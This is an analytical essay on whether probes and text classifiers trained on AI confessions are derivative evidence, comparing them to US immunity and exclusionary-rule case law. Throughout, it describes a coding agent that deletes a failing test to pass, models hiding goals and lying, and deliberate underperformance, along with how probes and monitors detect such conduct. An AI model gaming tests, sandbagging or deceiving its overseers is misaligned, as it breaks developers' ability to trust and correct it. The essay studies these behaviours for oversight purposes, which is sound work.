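# Probes and classifiers trained on AI self-reports: derivative evidence and retraining

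## Self-reports, detectors and the question of derivative evidence

An AI self-report is a model's statement describing its own misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or hiding a mistake. Some developers now train their models to make such statements, and OpenAI has promised not to hold them against the model during training. Developers also build detectors, which are trained systems that score a model's conduct for misbehaviour. A developer can use a model's self-reports to build a detector that later catches the same model or another copy of it. Lawyers call this kind of material derivative evidence, meaning evidence that someone found or produced by using a protected statement.

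Suppose a developer gives a coding agent (a language model that writes, tests and revises programs with little human help) a faulty program and a set of tests, one of which fails because of the fault. The agent deletes that test instead of fixing the fault, so the remaining tests pass and the automatic grader awards full marks. When the developer asks what it did, the agent admits deleting the test. Under the developer's rules, the agent earns a separate reward for the admission and keeps its full marks. Soon afterwards, the developer assembles examples to train a detector and labels this episode as misbehaviour because of the admission. A month later, the detector flags the agent on an unrelated job.

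The case is hypothetical, but its parts exist. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the same trick, an agent that passes by deleting the test that exposes the bug. They released 173,561 recorded coding sessions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained detectors on them. About a fifth of the sessions contain a shortcut of this general kind. Their work does not include the admission, which comes from a different line of research.

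### The confession method

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own shortcuts. The method is used during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

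The model first answers the user, and graders score this main answer on qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. The developer then sends a system message requesting a "ConfessionReport". In reply, the model writes a confession that lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have satisfied, states whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession, based on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score is not part of the reward for the main answer.

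One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which was enough to fool a weak grader. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not met. The coding agent's confession would likewise list the instruction to make the tests pass by repairing the program, mark it as not met, and state that the agent had removed the failing test.

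*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly, because telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn reward for the confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the hack. But even if a false denial would fool the confession grader half the time, an honest admission earns more reward on average as soon as the grader can verify it more than half the time, and a model that has tampered with a test can point to the tampering. The paper compares the arrangement to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model turns itself in and collects a reward for doing so, while keeping the reward for the original misdeed. Unlike a tip line, however, a confession doesn't protect the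 model with anonymity, because the developer can look up which model made it and in which episode.

Grading confessions does not require ground-truth labels, which are outside verdicts on whether the model broke a rule. OpenAI explains that where such verdicts exist, a developer can penalise the violation directly and has less need of a confession. Barak and colleagues add that a developer can therefore run confession training across all of its ordinary training tasks, not only in specially built traps. Both points make confessions attractive as training data for a detector, because they could be plentiful and are most informative on tasks where the developer has no other record of what went wrong.

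The method rewards the answer and the confession separately, but the same weights produce both, so training on confessions could in principle change how the model behaves in its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises this as a drawback and proposes using a detachable set of extra weights that does the reporting and stays switched off while the main model works. Barak and colleagues count the shared weights as a possible strength, because a confessing model can draw on the internal computation that produced its answer. On either view, "not held against the model" describes how the developer calculates a reward, and does not guarantee that training on confessions leaves the model's other behavior unchanged.

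Some self-reports come without a promise. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which the model answers a factual question, wrongly in half of them, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. The fine-tuned model also admitted to hidden objectives that the researchers had given it, even when instructed to keep them secret. The model learns by imitating examples, so there is no task reward to keep separate from its admissions. Li and colleagues present the technique as useful for "incriminating misaligned AIs". Below, "confession" means a self-report of OpenAI's kind, a separate output that the developer trains and scores for honesty alone.

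### What the promise covers

OpenAI promises that "nothing the model says in its confession is held against it during training", and explains that the confession can neither hurt nor help the reward for the main answer. These two statements firmly protect one thing, the score the model received for the answer it is confessing about. In the opening case, the developer has kept the promise to the letter, since the agent still has its full score.

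OpenAI does not rule out using an admission to train a detector, or running that detector on the model after release. It also does not promise the model that nobody will act on a confession. It describes confessions as a "monitoring and diagnostic tool" in both training and deployment, and a monitoring tool is of little use if the developer is not allowed to act on what it finds.

A developer can later feed a detector's score back into reinforcement learning as a penalty, which may conflict with the phrase "during training". Jiang and colleagues did this with their detector, and with strong penalties the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. Their detector was trained on other labels. If it had been trained on confessions, each admission would have indirectly lowered the reward for later answers of the same kind, while leaving the reward for the original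 answer unchanged. A developer could say that this honours the promise, since no confession changed the score of the answer it described. An equally natural reading is that the developer held the admission against the model during training, only later and through the detector. OpenAI's text does not settle which reading is right.

### Probes and text classifiers

Detectors come in two types, and they differ in what they take as input. A probe reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally while it reads and writes text. A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own list of numbers. Write one such list as *h*. In its simplest form, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as logistic regression at a single layer and token,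 a probe turns *h* into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights *w* are a list of the same length as *h*. The product *w* · *h* is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, *b* is a constant, and σ converts *w* · *h* + *b* to a number between 0 and 1. Real activations have thousands of entries. In a two-entry example with *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82.

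The weights come from labelled examples. A label is a mark, *y* = 1 for misbehaviour and *y* = 0 for its absence, that somebody or something has attached to each training episode. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible over all the examples:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

When *p* is 0.82, the loss is about 0.20 if the label is 1 and about 1.70 if the label is 0. Training on the same activations therefore moves the weights in opposite directions depending on the label. In the opening case, the label came from the agent's admission.

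A detector flags an episode as suspect when its score passes a threshold, which the developer chooses based on the error rate they will accept. The example above would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define their probes in the same way. The simplest version averages over tokens to give a whole conversation one score. They set the threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms, giving some false alarms the most weight. Hollinsworth and colleagues illustrate their detector with a threshold at which it would flag 1% of innocent steps.

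Labels involve choices too. Jiang and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5.4, examine the programming problem, the tests before and after the agent's work, the final files and the results of running them. GPT-5.4 then recorded whether the agent had tampered with tests or taken some other shortcut. The researchers made two sets of labels from these verdicts. The first counts an agent as misbehaving if it deletes a failing test, whether or not the deletion helps it pass. The second counts it only if the shortcut succeeds, so an agent that deletes one test and then fails another is not counted. Detectors trained on the second set were poor at ranking attempts on problems where the agent could edit the tests. Neither set uses the agent's statements about itself, and for deleted tests, at least, the files are sufficient evidence.

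A text classifier is a detector that reads what the model wrote or did, without access to its activations. Jiang and colleagues tried several, including a logistic regression on word frequencies and a small code-reading network that they fine-tuned on their labels. Other developers give a large language model a transcript and written instructions on what to look for, but doing this for every conversation takes a lot of compute. Probes need far less because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Google has deployed probes on Gemini, though it uses them to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks, not to detect misconduct by Gemini itself.

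Probes and text classifiers perform about equally well on much ordinary misconduct. In tests where agents pursued a hidden side task, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes scored 98.7% on a measure where 50% is chance, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. Probes have a clearer advantage in another of their experiments, in which two models both deny having a certain hidden goal and one of them is lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a text classifier has almost nothing to distinguish them by. A probe larger than the simple one described above told the two models apart with a score of 99.5%. The researchers could label these examples because they knew which goal each model had been given. If a model had a goal nobody planted, its developer would not have this knowledge, and an honest self-report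 might be the only label available.

The term "self-report probe" can mislead. Jiang and colleagues use it for detectors built by appending a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript, filling in the answer "Yes", and reading the model's activations at that point. The researchers wrote the answer, so the model has reported nothing, and such a probe can be wholly independent of any self-report. Whether a probe depends on self-reports is determined by the source of its data, labels and design choices, and even a probe with an ordinary name may depend on thousands of them.

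### The two questions

It is unclear whether the detector's flag on the coding agent a month later is derivative evidence. The developer has not quoted the admission, and the flag rests on new conduct in a new task. But the detector's weights partly reflect a label that came from the agent's confession. That label may have been one among many thousands, and the detector might have raised the same flag without it. The developer could also have found the deletion by comparing the test files, as Jiang and colleagues' labelling model did, but relied on the confession instead. Courts have had to decide how much it should matter that evidence obtained through a person's statement could have been found without it.

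The other question is whether the developer can fix this by retraining. Suppose it discards every label that rests on an admission, has a labelling model judge the episodes from the files alone, and fits a new detector. If the old flag was tainted, meaning it depended on the protected statement in a way that would bar its use under a given rule, the new labels may remove all of the taint or only some of it. Some could remain because the developer might have thought of looking for deleted tests, or picked these episodes for labelling, only after reading the confession. Requiring a clean detector, one built without using the self-report in its data, labels or design choices, is therefore stricter than requiring fresh labels.

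The reason to protect self-reports is that developers want to learn about misbehaviour they would otherwise miss, and a model that has learned to expect its admissions to be used against it has less reason to make them. A promise of protection also has to be believable. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* describes this as difficult by default, since people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them.

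No law obliges a developer to offer this protection. According to Justia's history of the American privilege against self-incrimination, the privilege grew out of the principle that no official tribunal could require a person to accuse himself under oath. An AI system is not a person in that sense. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that current US law gives AI systems no independent rights or duties, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to keep it that way. Any protection for a confessing model therefore depends on the developer's own policy, and the legal rules on derivative evidence are a useful guide for writing one.

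## Legal tests for evidence derived from a protected statement

American courts deal with derivative evidence in two settings. In the first, the police have broken the law to obtain something, and the court must decide what other evidence to exclude as a result. In the second, the government has promised not to use a witness's testimony against them, and the court must decide whether the promise also covers evidence derived from that testimony. Judges often borrow from cases in one setting when deciding cases in the other, but the reasons for the protection differ, and so does what the prosecution must prove.

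### Illegally obtained evidence and immunity for testimony

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Williams* (1984) traces the law on illegally obtained evidence back to *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Federal agents had unlawfully seized a company's papers. After a court ordered their return, prosecutors used what they had learned from the papers to subpoena them. The Supreme Court refused to allow this. Justice Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all", but that the facts do not become "sacred and inaccessible". The government may still prove them if it learns of them from an independent source.

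Lawyers call evidence derived from an illegality "fruit of the poisonous tree". By 1984 the Court justified excluding such evidence mainly as a deterrent, since police have less reason to break the rules if they gain nothing by it. The Court also thought exclusion harmed society, so it said the prosecution should end up in the position it would have been in if the police had obeyed the law, and not a worse one.

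Under a federal statute of 1970, a court can order a witness to answer incriminating questions in exchange for immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who still refused to answer a federal grand jury in California argued that the Constitution entitled them to transactional immunity, which is complete protection from prosecution for the offence that the questions concern. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that use and derivative-use immunity was enough. Under this narrower protection, the government may still prosecute the witness, but it may not use the testimony or any information "directly or indirectly derived" from it. In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), the Court had found an older statute inadequate because it protected only the testimony itself and left prosecutors free to use the testimony to search for other evidence.

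A developer could offer these three levels of protection to the coding agent that admitted deleting a test. Use immunity alone would keep the confession out of the agent's reward but let the developer use it in any other way. Derivative-use immunity would also stop the developer from acting against the agent based on a detector trained on the confession. Transactional immunity would rule out any penalty for deleting that test, even if a separate audit of the files revealed the deletion.

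Derivative-use immunity is strong largely because the government bears the burden of proof. Once a defendant shows that they testified under immunity about matters related to the prosecution, the government must prove that its evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony. In *Kastigar*, the Court specified that prosecutors may not use the testimony as an "investigatory lead" or use evidence they obtained by focusing on the witness because of what the witness disclosed. By contrast, a defendant who complains of a coerced confession must first win a hearing on whether the confession was voluntary.

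Justice Marshall doubted in dissent that the government's burden would protect anyone. He reasoned, as Modi (2017) recounts in *Toward an International Right Against Self-Incrimination*, that only the prosecutors can trace how a piece of information led to a piece of evidence. A witness who suspects a leak will therefore struggle to prove it, and the government can meet its burden "by mere assertion". A model is in an even weaker position because it ordinarily has no access to the training records of the detector that flags it.

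A developer's promise about self-reports is closer to immunity than to exclusion. The developer does nothing unlawful by asking a model what it did, so there is no misconduct for exclusion to deter. Legislatures grant immunity because, as the Court observed in *Kastigar*, only the people involved in many offences can give useful testimony about them, and developers value confessions for much the same reason. Both forms of protection also make an exception for dishonesty. The federal statute lets the government prosecute an immunised witness for perjury, and OpenAI's method gives a dishonest confession a low reward.

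The comparison is weaker on compulsion. A court order makes a witness like Kastigar give up a constitutional right to silence, so the Constitution sets the minimum protection the witness must receive in return. A model has no such right, so in that respect its self-report resembles a statement that a suspect makes voluntarily under an agreement with prosecutors. In *United States v. Otunyo* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that in such cases the agreement alone determines the protection, and a defendant who alleges a breach has to prove it. A developer that wanted to match *Kastigar*'s protection would have to write both the ban on derivative use and the burden of proof into its policy.

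### Independent source

Evidence has an independent source if investigators actually obtained it by a route that did not depend on the illegality or the protected statement. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of an unlawful entry that reveals facts *x* and *y*. If the police learn a third fact, *z*, by other means, *z* has an independent source. Facts *x* and *y* can also have one if the police learn them again by a lawful route that the entry did not influence.

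In April 1983, federal agents watching suspected drug dealers forced their way into a warehouse in South Boston without a warrant. They saw bales of what turned out to be marijuana and left them in place. The agents then applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry or anything they had seen inside. About eight hours after the break-in, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales.

The Court ruled, by four votes to three, that a trial court could admit the bales even though the agents had already seen them, provided the later search was "genuinely independent". The search would fail that test if what the agents saw had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if information from the entry had affected the magistrate's decision to grant it. The government has to convince the trial court that neither happened. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial judge had never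 explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway.

If a developer relabels the coding agent's episodes with a model that is given only the files, the model has no access to the confession, just as the magistrate was not told about the break-in. The new labels would still fail the test if the developer ordered them because of the confession.

The justices also disagreed about which hypothetical to consider. Marshall, dissenting again, asked whether agents who had broken in and found nothing would still have come back with a warrant. The majority thought this irrelevant because the proper comparison is with a world in which the agents never entered. For a detector, then, the comparison is with a world in which the model made no self-report, not one in which it reported that it had done nothing wrong.

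Marshall's larger objection was that the same team had carried out both searches, so the only evidence of independence was the agents' own account of their intentions. He wanted facts that a court could check. The clearest case of independence, he wrote, is a separate investigation by people with no access to what the illegal search revealed. The majority did not require this and replied that a trial court need not accept implausible assurances from the police.

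*Otunyo* gives an example of a checkable fact. In November 2018 Kelvin Otunyo, who was charged with bank fraud, gave prosecutors the passcode to his iPhone. He later objected to their use of messages from the phone. But the FBI had already cracked the passcode with unlocking software, and its record of the passcode was dated 26 October, a week before he disclosed it. Prosecutors told the court they had asked for the passcode only to test his honesty. The judge rejected his motion on other grounds as well, but added that the government could have met even the *Kastigar* burden.

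### Inevitable discovery

Investigators who found evidence through a statement sometimes argue that they would have found it lawfully anyway. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Nix*. In December 1968, a ten-year-old girl disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa. The police arrested a man named Williams in another city and told his lawyer that they would not question him on the drive back. On the way, a detective urged him to think of the girl's parents, who he said should be able to give her a Christian burial. Williams then led the officers to her body. In 1977, the Court ruled that the detective had violated Williams's right to counsel. At a second trial, prosecutors left out his statements but introduced evidence of the body's condition.

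The body had no independent source, since the police had found it through Williams. But 200 volunteers had been searching for it that day. Their organiser had divided maps of two counties into a grid and told the teams to check ditches and culverts. He testified that he would have continued into the next county the same way, and that he called off the search only because Williams had begun to cooperate. The body lay beside a culvert, two and a half miles from where the search had stopped, and according to testimony the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to reach it. The Court held that they would have found it, so it admitted the evidence.

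Under this rule the prosecution must prove inevitable discovery by a preponderance of the evidence, a standard the Eleventh Circuit (2021) restated as "more likely than not". It does not have to show that the police acted in good faith. Justice Brennan, joined by Marshall, accepted the exception but wanted the prosecution to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, because the court must make a finding about something that never happened. Justice Stevens agreed with the outcome for a narrower reason. He reasoned that the prosecution had to resolve the uncertainty because the violation had created it, and that it could do so only because a search was already under way.

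Inevitable discovery requires that investigators would have found the evidence lawfully, not just that they could have. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Inevitable Discovery Independent Source*, a manual for prosecutors, cites an appeals court's statement that good grounds for a search do not make a discovery inevitable without a chain of events that would have led to a lawful one. In the coding agent's case, a developer has an argument like Iowa's if it was already comparing the test files in all episodes or had scheduled the comparison, but not if it merely had the files and the software to compare them.

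The law is less clear on whether prosecutors can rely on inevitable discovery against someone who testified under immunity, and neither *Kastigar* nor *Nix* decides the question. One argument for allowing it is that the Court cited *Kastigar* in *Nix* when it explained that the police should end up in the same position as if nothing had gone wrong. By that reasoning, using evidence that would have surfaced anyway leaves both sides where they would have been if the witness had stayed silent.

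The wording of *Kastigar* better fits a stricter reading, with no exception for evidence the government would have found anyway. It requires the government to prove that its evidence "is derived from" a wholly independent source, and a body that the police found through a suspect's words is not. The immunity statute contains no such exception. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office lists violations of the Fourth, Fifth and Sixth Amendments as situations where the inevitable discovery exception can apply, but a lawful grant of immunity violates none of them. A developer that models its policy on immunity should say whether it may use evidence derived from a protected statement if it would have found that evidence anyway.

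### Attenuation

A link between an illegality and evidence can also be real but too weak to matter. In *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about unlawful wiretaps, the Supreme Court accepted that a connection may become so attenuated that the taint disappears. Under the test courts still use, from *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), a judge asks whether investigators obtained the evidence by exploiting the illegality or by means "sufficiently distinguishable to be purged of the primary taint".

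In *Wong Sun*, narcotics agents broke into James Toy's home without adequate grounds and arrested him. What Toy told them led them to another man, who handed over heroin. The Court excluded Toy's statements and the heroin from the case against Toy. The agents had also arrested Wong Sun unlawfully and then released him. Several days later he returned voluntarily and made a statement, which the Court allowed prosecutors to use against him. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Court placed the burden of proof on the prosecution and told judges to consider how much time had passed, what had happened in between and how flagrant the misconduct was.

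The precedents offer limited support for an argument a developer might make from attenuation, that one confession among many thousands of labels hardly affects a detector. Wong Sun's own decision to return broke the connection with his arrest, but a training program makes no such decision, so the question for a detector is how large the confession's effect was. Immunity law is also stricter than the law on illegal searches. In *Kastigar* the Court called the ban on use total and did not describe an exception for weak links.

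### Witnesses who have heard the testimony

The closest legal parallel to a detector trained on confessions may be a witness who has heard a defendant's protected testimony and then testifies at trial. The witness already knew about the events they describe, but what they heard may have changed their account in ways that not even the witness can separate out.

In 1987 Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council's staff, testified to Congress under immunity about the Iran–Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Many future witnesses in his prosecution watched the hearings on television. A jury convicted North on three counts, but in 1990 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit vacated all three convictions in *United States v. Oliver L. North* because the trial judge had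 not held a full hearing on whether the prosecution had used the immunised testimony.

According to Modi, the appeals court treated witnesses' use of North's testimony to refresh their memories, focus their thoughts, organise their evidence or change what they said as forbidden. The order in *United States v. Oliver L. North* required the trial judge to go through the evidence "witness-by-witness" and, if necessary, "line-by-line and item-by-item". For each witness, the prosecution had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that neither the witness nor the prosecutors questioning them had used the testimony in any way. It could do this by proving that the witness had never been exposed to the testimony, or that prosecutors had recorded the witness's evidence beforehand.

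Chief Judge Wald objected to the line-by-line inquiry in *United States v. Oliver L. North* and would have upheld the convictions. On rehearing, in *United States v. North*, the court found merit in only one of the prosecutor's new objections. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. The year after the rehearing, the same court reversed the convictions of North's superior, the former National Security Advisor John Poindexter. In *United States v. Poindexter*, it held that the prosecutor had not shown that Poindexter's compelled testimony went unused at his trial.

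*United States v. Allen* (2017) applied similar reasoning to a single witness. British regulators had compelled two London bankers to testify about the manipulation of interest rates. A former colleague, Paul Robson, read their testimony in the files of the case against him, and his account changed afterward. He later gave evidence for the American prosecution. As Modi explains, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit required affirmative proof that the compelled testimony had not shaped or altered what Robson said, and would not accept self-serving statements that the evidence was free of taint. The prosecution could not supply that proof, and the court overturned the convictions.

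A detector's weights, like Robson's memory, combine material from many sources without recording where each part came from. Under the reasoning in *Allen*, a developer could not establish that a flag was independent of the confession just by asserting it. But developers can obtain better proof than prosecutors can. A copy of the detector saved before the confession is equivalent to evidence recorded in advance. A developer can also retrain the detector without the confession and compare the flags, whereas nobody can erase a witness's memory and ask the same question again.

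### Recognition, fingerprints and documents

Eyewitness cases raise a narrower form of the same problem. In *United States v. Wade* (1967), two bank employees picked a robbery suspect out of a lineup held without his lawyer, then identified him again at trial. The Supreme Court ruled that the courtroom identification was admissible only if prosecutors proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that it rested on what the employees saw during the robbery and not on the lineup. The Court told judges to consider how good a view the witness had of the crime, how well the witness's earlier description matched the suspect, whether the witness had previously failed to identify him, and how much time had passed.

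In *United States v. Crews* (1980), police detained a young man without adequate grounds and photographed him. A robbery victim recognised him from the photograph and then in a lineup. The trial court excluded both identifications. The Supreme Court still allowed the victim to identify him in court, because she had formed her memory of the robber before the unlawful detention.

*Wade* and *Crews* suggest looking at what the detector could recognise before it was trained on the confession. If an earlier version already gave high scores to agents that deleted tests, there is a good argument that the later flag has an independent origin. That argument is much weaker if the earlier version repeatedly failed to flag such episodes.

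Two decisions about a man named Bynum show that identical evidence can be inadmissible from one source and admissible from another. In 1958 the District of Columbia Circuit excluded fingerprints that police had taken from him after an unlawful arrest. Two years later it allowed prosecutors to use an older set of his prints, which the FBI already had on file and which matched the crime-scene prints equally well. A retrained detector might flag the same episode with the same score as the old one. By the reasoning in the Bynum decisions, the admissibility of each flag would depend on where that detector's training material came from, not on whether the two results match.

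Older material can still be tainted, however, as *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) shows. Webster Hubbell, a former Justice Department official, received immunity and handed over 13,120 pages in response to a broadly worded subpoena. Prosecutors used the contents to charge him with tax offences and fraud. The documents existed before the subpoena, and nobody had forced Hubbell to write them, but the Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of the charges. By finding and selecting the papers, Hubbell had in effect testified that they existed and that he had them, and the government could not show that it already knew this. The court in *Otunyo* cites the case as an example of derivative use.

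The coding agent's session log was also in the developer's storage before the agent confessed. But if the developer found that log among thousands only because of the confession, then under *Hubbell* the fact that the log predates the confession would not make it independent of it.

### Nonevidentiary use

The hardest cases arise when the statement supplies no evidence and only influences an investigator's choices. Lawyers call this nonevidentiary use. Examples include using the statement to decide whom to prosecute, refuse a plea bargain, interpret other evidence or plan a cross-examination. Modi describes a split among the federal appeals courts over whether immunity forbids such use.

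The Eighth Circuit took the strict view in *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), where the lead prosecutor had read the defendant's immunised testimony. The court held that this could breach the immunity even if all the trial evidence had independent sources. The testimony had an "immeasurable subjective effect" on the prosecutor, who could not put it out of his mind while preparing the case. The Ninth Circuit has also used broad language, writing in a passage quoted in *Otunyo* that derivative-use immunity bars the government from using a statement to focus an investigation, interpret other evidence or plan trial strategy.

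Other courts consider this unworkable. The Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Byrd* (1985) that the government need only show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that what it uses at trial comes from legitimate independent sources. The Second Circuit took a similar position in *United States v. Mariani* (1988), and the First Circuit followed in 1989. These courts do not consider the immunity breached just because immunised testimony may have tangentially influenced a prosecutor's thinking. The First Circuit's main objection to *McDaniel* was that it would in practice give transactional immunity to any defendant whose testimony a prosecutor had read. The Supreme Court had held in *Kastigar* that the Constitution does not require transactional immunity. Modi regards the question as open.

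The choice between these views largely determines whether a developer that reads confessions can ever build a clean detector. Under *McDaniel*, the engineers who read the coding agent's admission could not design the replacement detector, even if its labels were independent, because they could not forget that agents delete tests. Under *Mariani* and *Byrd*, they could design it as long as its data and labels came from sources other than the admission.

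Even the lenient courts must follow *Kastigar*'s ban on investigatory leads, which covers evidence the government obtained by focusing on a witness because of their disclosures. Using the admission to decide which of the agent's episodes to label comes much closer to this than using it to form a general idea of what cheating looks like, which is the use the appeals courts disagree about. A developer that used confessions to choose its training episodes would have difficulty defending the resulting detector under either view.

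## How a self-report's content enters a detector

Whether these rules would apply to a detector depends on how the admission entered it. After the coding agent's admission, the developer builds the detector by writing categories, collecting and labeling transcripts, fitting the weights and choosing settings. The admission can influence any of these steps, by six routes. In the most direct route, the developer copies the admission into the training data, while in the least direct, a human reviewer only uses it to decide which transcripts to read.

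A finished linear probe stores very little: the weights *w*, the constant *b*, the layer it reads and the threshold. It keeps no list of the examples behind them. The way an example shapes the weights is easiest to see in the mass-mean probe, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes among its baselines. Its weights are the difference between two averages:

*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

The average of the activations over all episodes labelled as misbehaviour is *μ*₁, and the average over the rest is *μ*₀. An episode's label *y* determines which average includes its activations *h*.

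Logistic regression uses the same two inputs, *h* and *y*. In plain gradient descent, each example moves the weights by an amount proportional to (*y* − *p*)*h*. In the earlier example, with *h* = (2, −1) and *p* at about 0.82, a label of 1 moves them in the direction (0.36, −0.18) and a label of 0 in the direction (−1.64, 0.82). A confession can supply *h* or *y*. It can also affect which episodes the developer includes or which settings they choose outside this calculation.

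### Borrowed examples

When an agent admits to deleting a test, a developer can use the admission as a training example. A text classifier trains on the wording of the admission, while a probe trains on the activations recorded as the agent writes it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a probe partly from such material at the British government's AI Security Institute. They instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They asked each model which country a famous city is in, then asked whether it had lied. They trained the probe on the activations at the token where the model answered yes or no. Some of the training examples therefore capture a model admitting a lie, although the researchers had staged both the lie and the admission.

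In this method, the confession is used as an example but does not determine the label. The researchers knew which answers were lies because they had written the instructions and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. The models' answers still affected the data somewhat, because the researchers discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed.

When a developer uses an agent's admission as a training example, the admission's activations contribute to the probe's weight vector *w*. In a text classifier based on word frequencies, this influence may even be visible, because the classifier keeps a separate weight for each word in its vocabulary, including words that occur only in confessions. If the agent had stayed silent, the example would not exist. Relabelling the example can't make it independent of the protected statement, because the example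 is the statement itself.

Activations recorded during the confession may also contain information about the deletion that the agent doesn't state, because a confessing model can draw on the computation behind its original answer.

### Borrowed labels

In the opening case, the developer takes only a label, *y*, from the confession. The agent confesses after finishing its answer, when the log of the deletion already exists. The developer either has the activations for that log, *h*, or can recompute them. As Jiang and colleagues note about their own detector, a model's activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point. A later confession therefore cannot change *h*.

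A person or program has to reduce a confession's list of findings to a 0 or a 1 before it can serve as a label. When Barak and colleagues evaluated confessions, they had a judge model sort them into five groups, according to whether they named an instruction that the misbehaviour broke, mentioned the misbehaviour without counting it as a failure, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out, or explicitly denied it. In a test of deliberate underperformance, models often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying that they had done so to avoid a high score. A developer must decide which of these confessions to label as misbehaviour, so a label taken from a confession also reflects the developer's judgement.

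Changing the labels on a fixed set of transcripts can reverse what a detector learns from them. Jiang and colleagues labeled the same transcripts in two ways, once for attempted shortcuts and once for successful ones. They then measured how often each detector scored an attempted shortcut above an honest session on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where the agent could edit the tests, their probes scored between 0.96 and 1 when trained on the labels for attempts, and between 0.13 and 0.65 when trained on the labels for successes. Most of the probes trained on successes therefore tended to rank cheating below honest work. But the two sets differ in thousands of labels, with 11,003 positive examples in one and 294 in the other for this part of the training data. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing many labels at once and provides little evidence about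 the effect of a single confession.

If the agent had not confessed, the effect on the detector would depend on how the developer treats unconfessed episodes. The developer could leave the transcript out of the training data, or label it clean, which would push the detector's weights in the opposite direction. Labeling unconfessed episodes clean would also introduce errors, since OpenAI found that its model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average across its tests.

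Unlike a borrowed example, a borrowed label is replaceable, because the developer can keep *h* and obtain a new *y* from the test files.

### Seeds for synthetic examples

Developers often have too few real examples of misconduct to train a probe, so they ask a language model to write some. If an agent admits to removing an inconvenient test, a developer might paste the admission into a prompt and ask another model to invent 300 sessions in which an agent does the same.

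Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, generated training data with a prompt that could easily include material from a self-report. The prompt contained a one-line task, a definition of the category and one handwritten example contrasting good and bad conduct. The model then generated new conversations in batches until there were 300 of each class. A more detailed version of the prompt also listed the kinds of conversation that the probe would have to judge. If a developer takes the example or an item on that list from a model's confession, hundreds of training examples can be based on it without repeating any of its words.

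A small number of these examples may be enough to affect a probe. Checkervarty found that a probe typically got half of its improvement on a given kind of conversation from the first 7 to 11 synthetic samples of that kind. Those probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that followed the user's instructions, so the figures may not apply to probes that detect cheating by agents.

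The same experiments suggest how much a detector would lose without the seed. When Checkervarty removed all samples of one kind, the remaining kinds still produced 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only about two thirds for instruction following. A detector might therefore learn to recognise test deletion from synthetic examples of other kinds of cheating, but the developer would have to test this. The absence of a self-report would also make little difference if an engineer would have written a similar example by hand.

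The detector is trained on invented sessions, and its training data need not include the confession itself. To find the examples derived from the confession, the developer needs a record of which prompt produced each example.

### Categories and rubrics

A confession can also contribute only the idea of a behaviour to look for. After reading the coding agent's confession, the developer adds "test deletion" to the list of behaviours that its labelling model checks for. The labelling model then reads other transcripts and classifies each one independently.

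Reviewers add new labels to their lists as they read transcripts. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, started by labelling agent transcripts for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Its staff then added labels for other things they found while reading, which were hardcoded answers, brute-force solutions and signs that a model had recognised the task as a test. A model's confession can also prompt reviewers to add a label.

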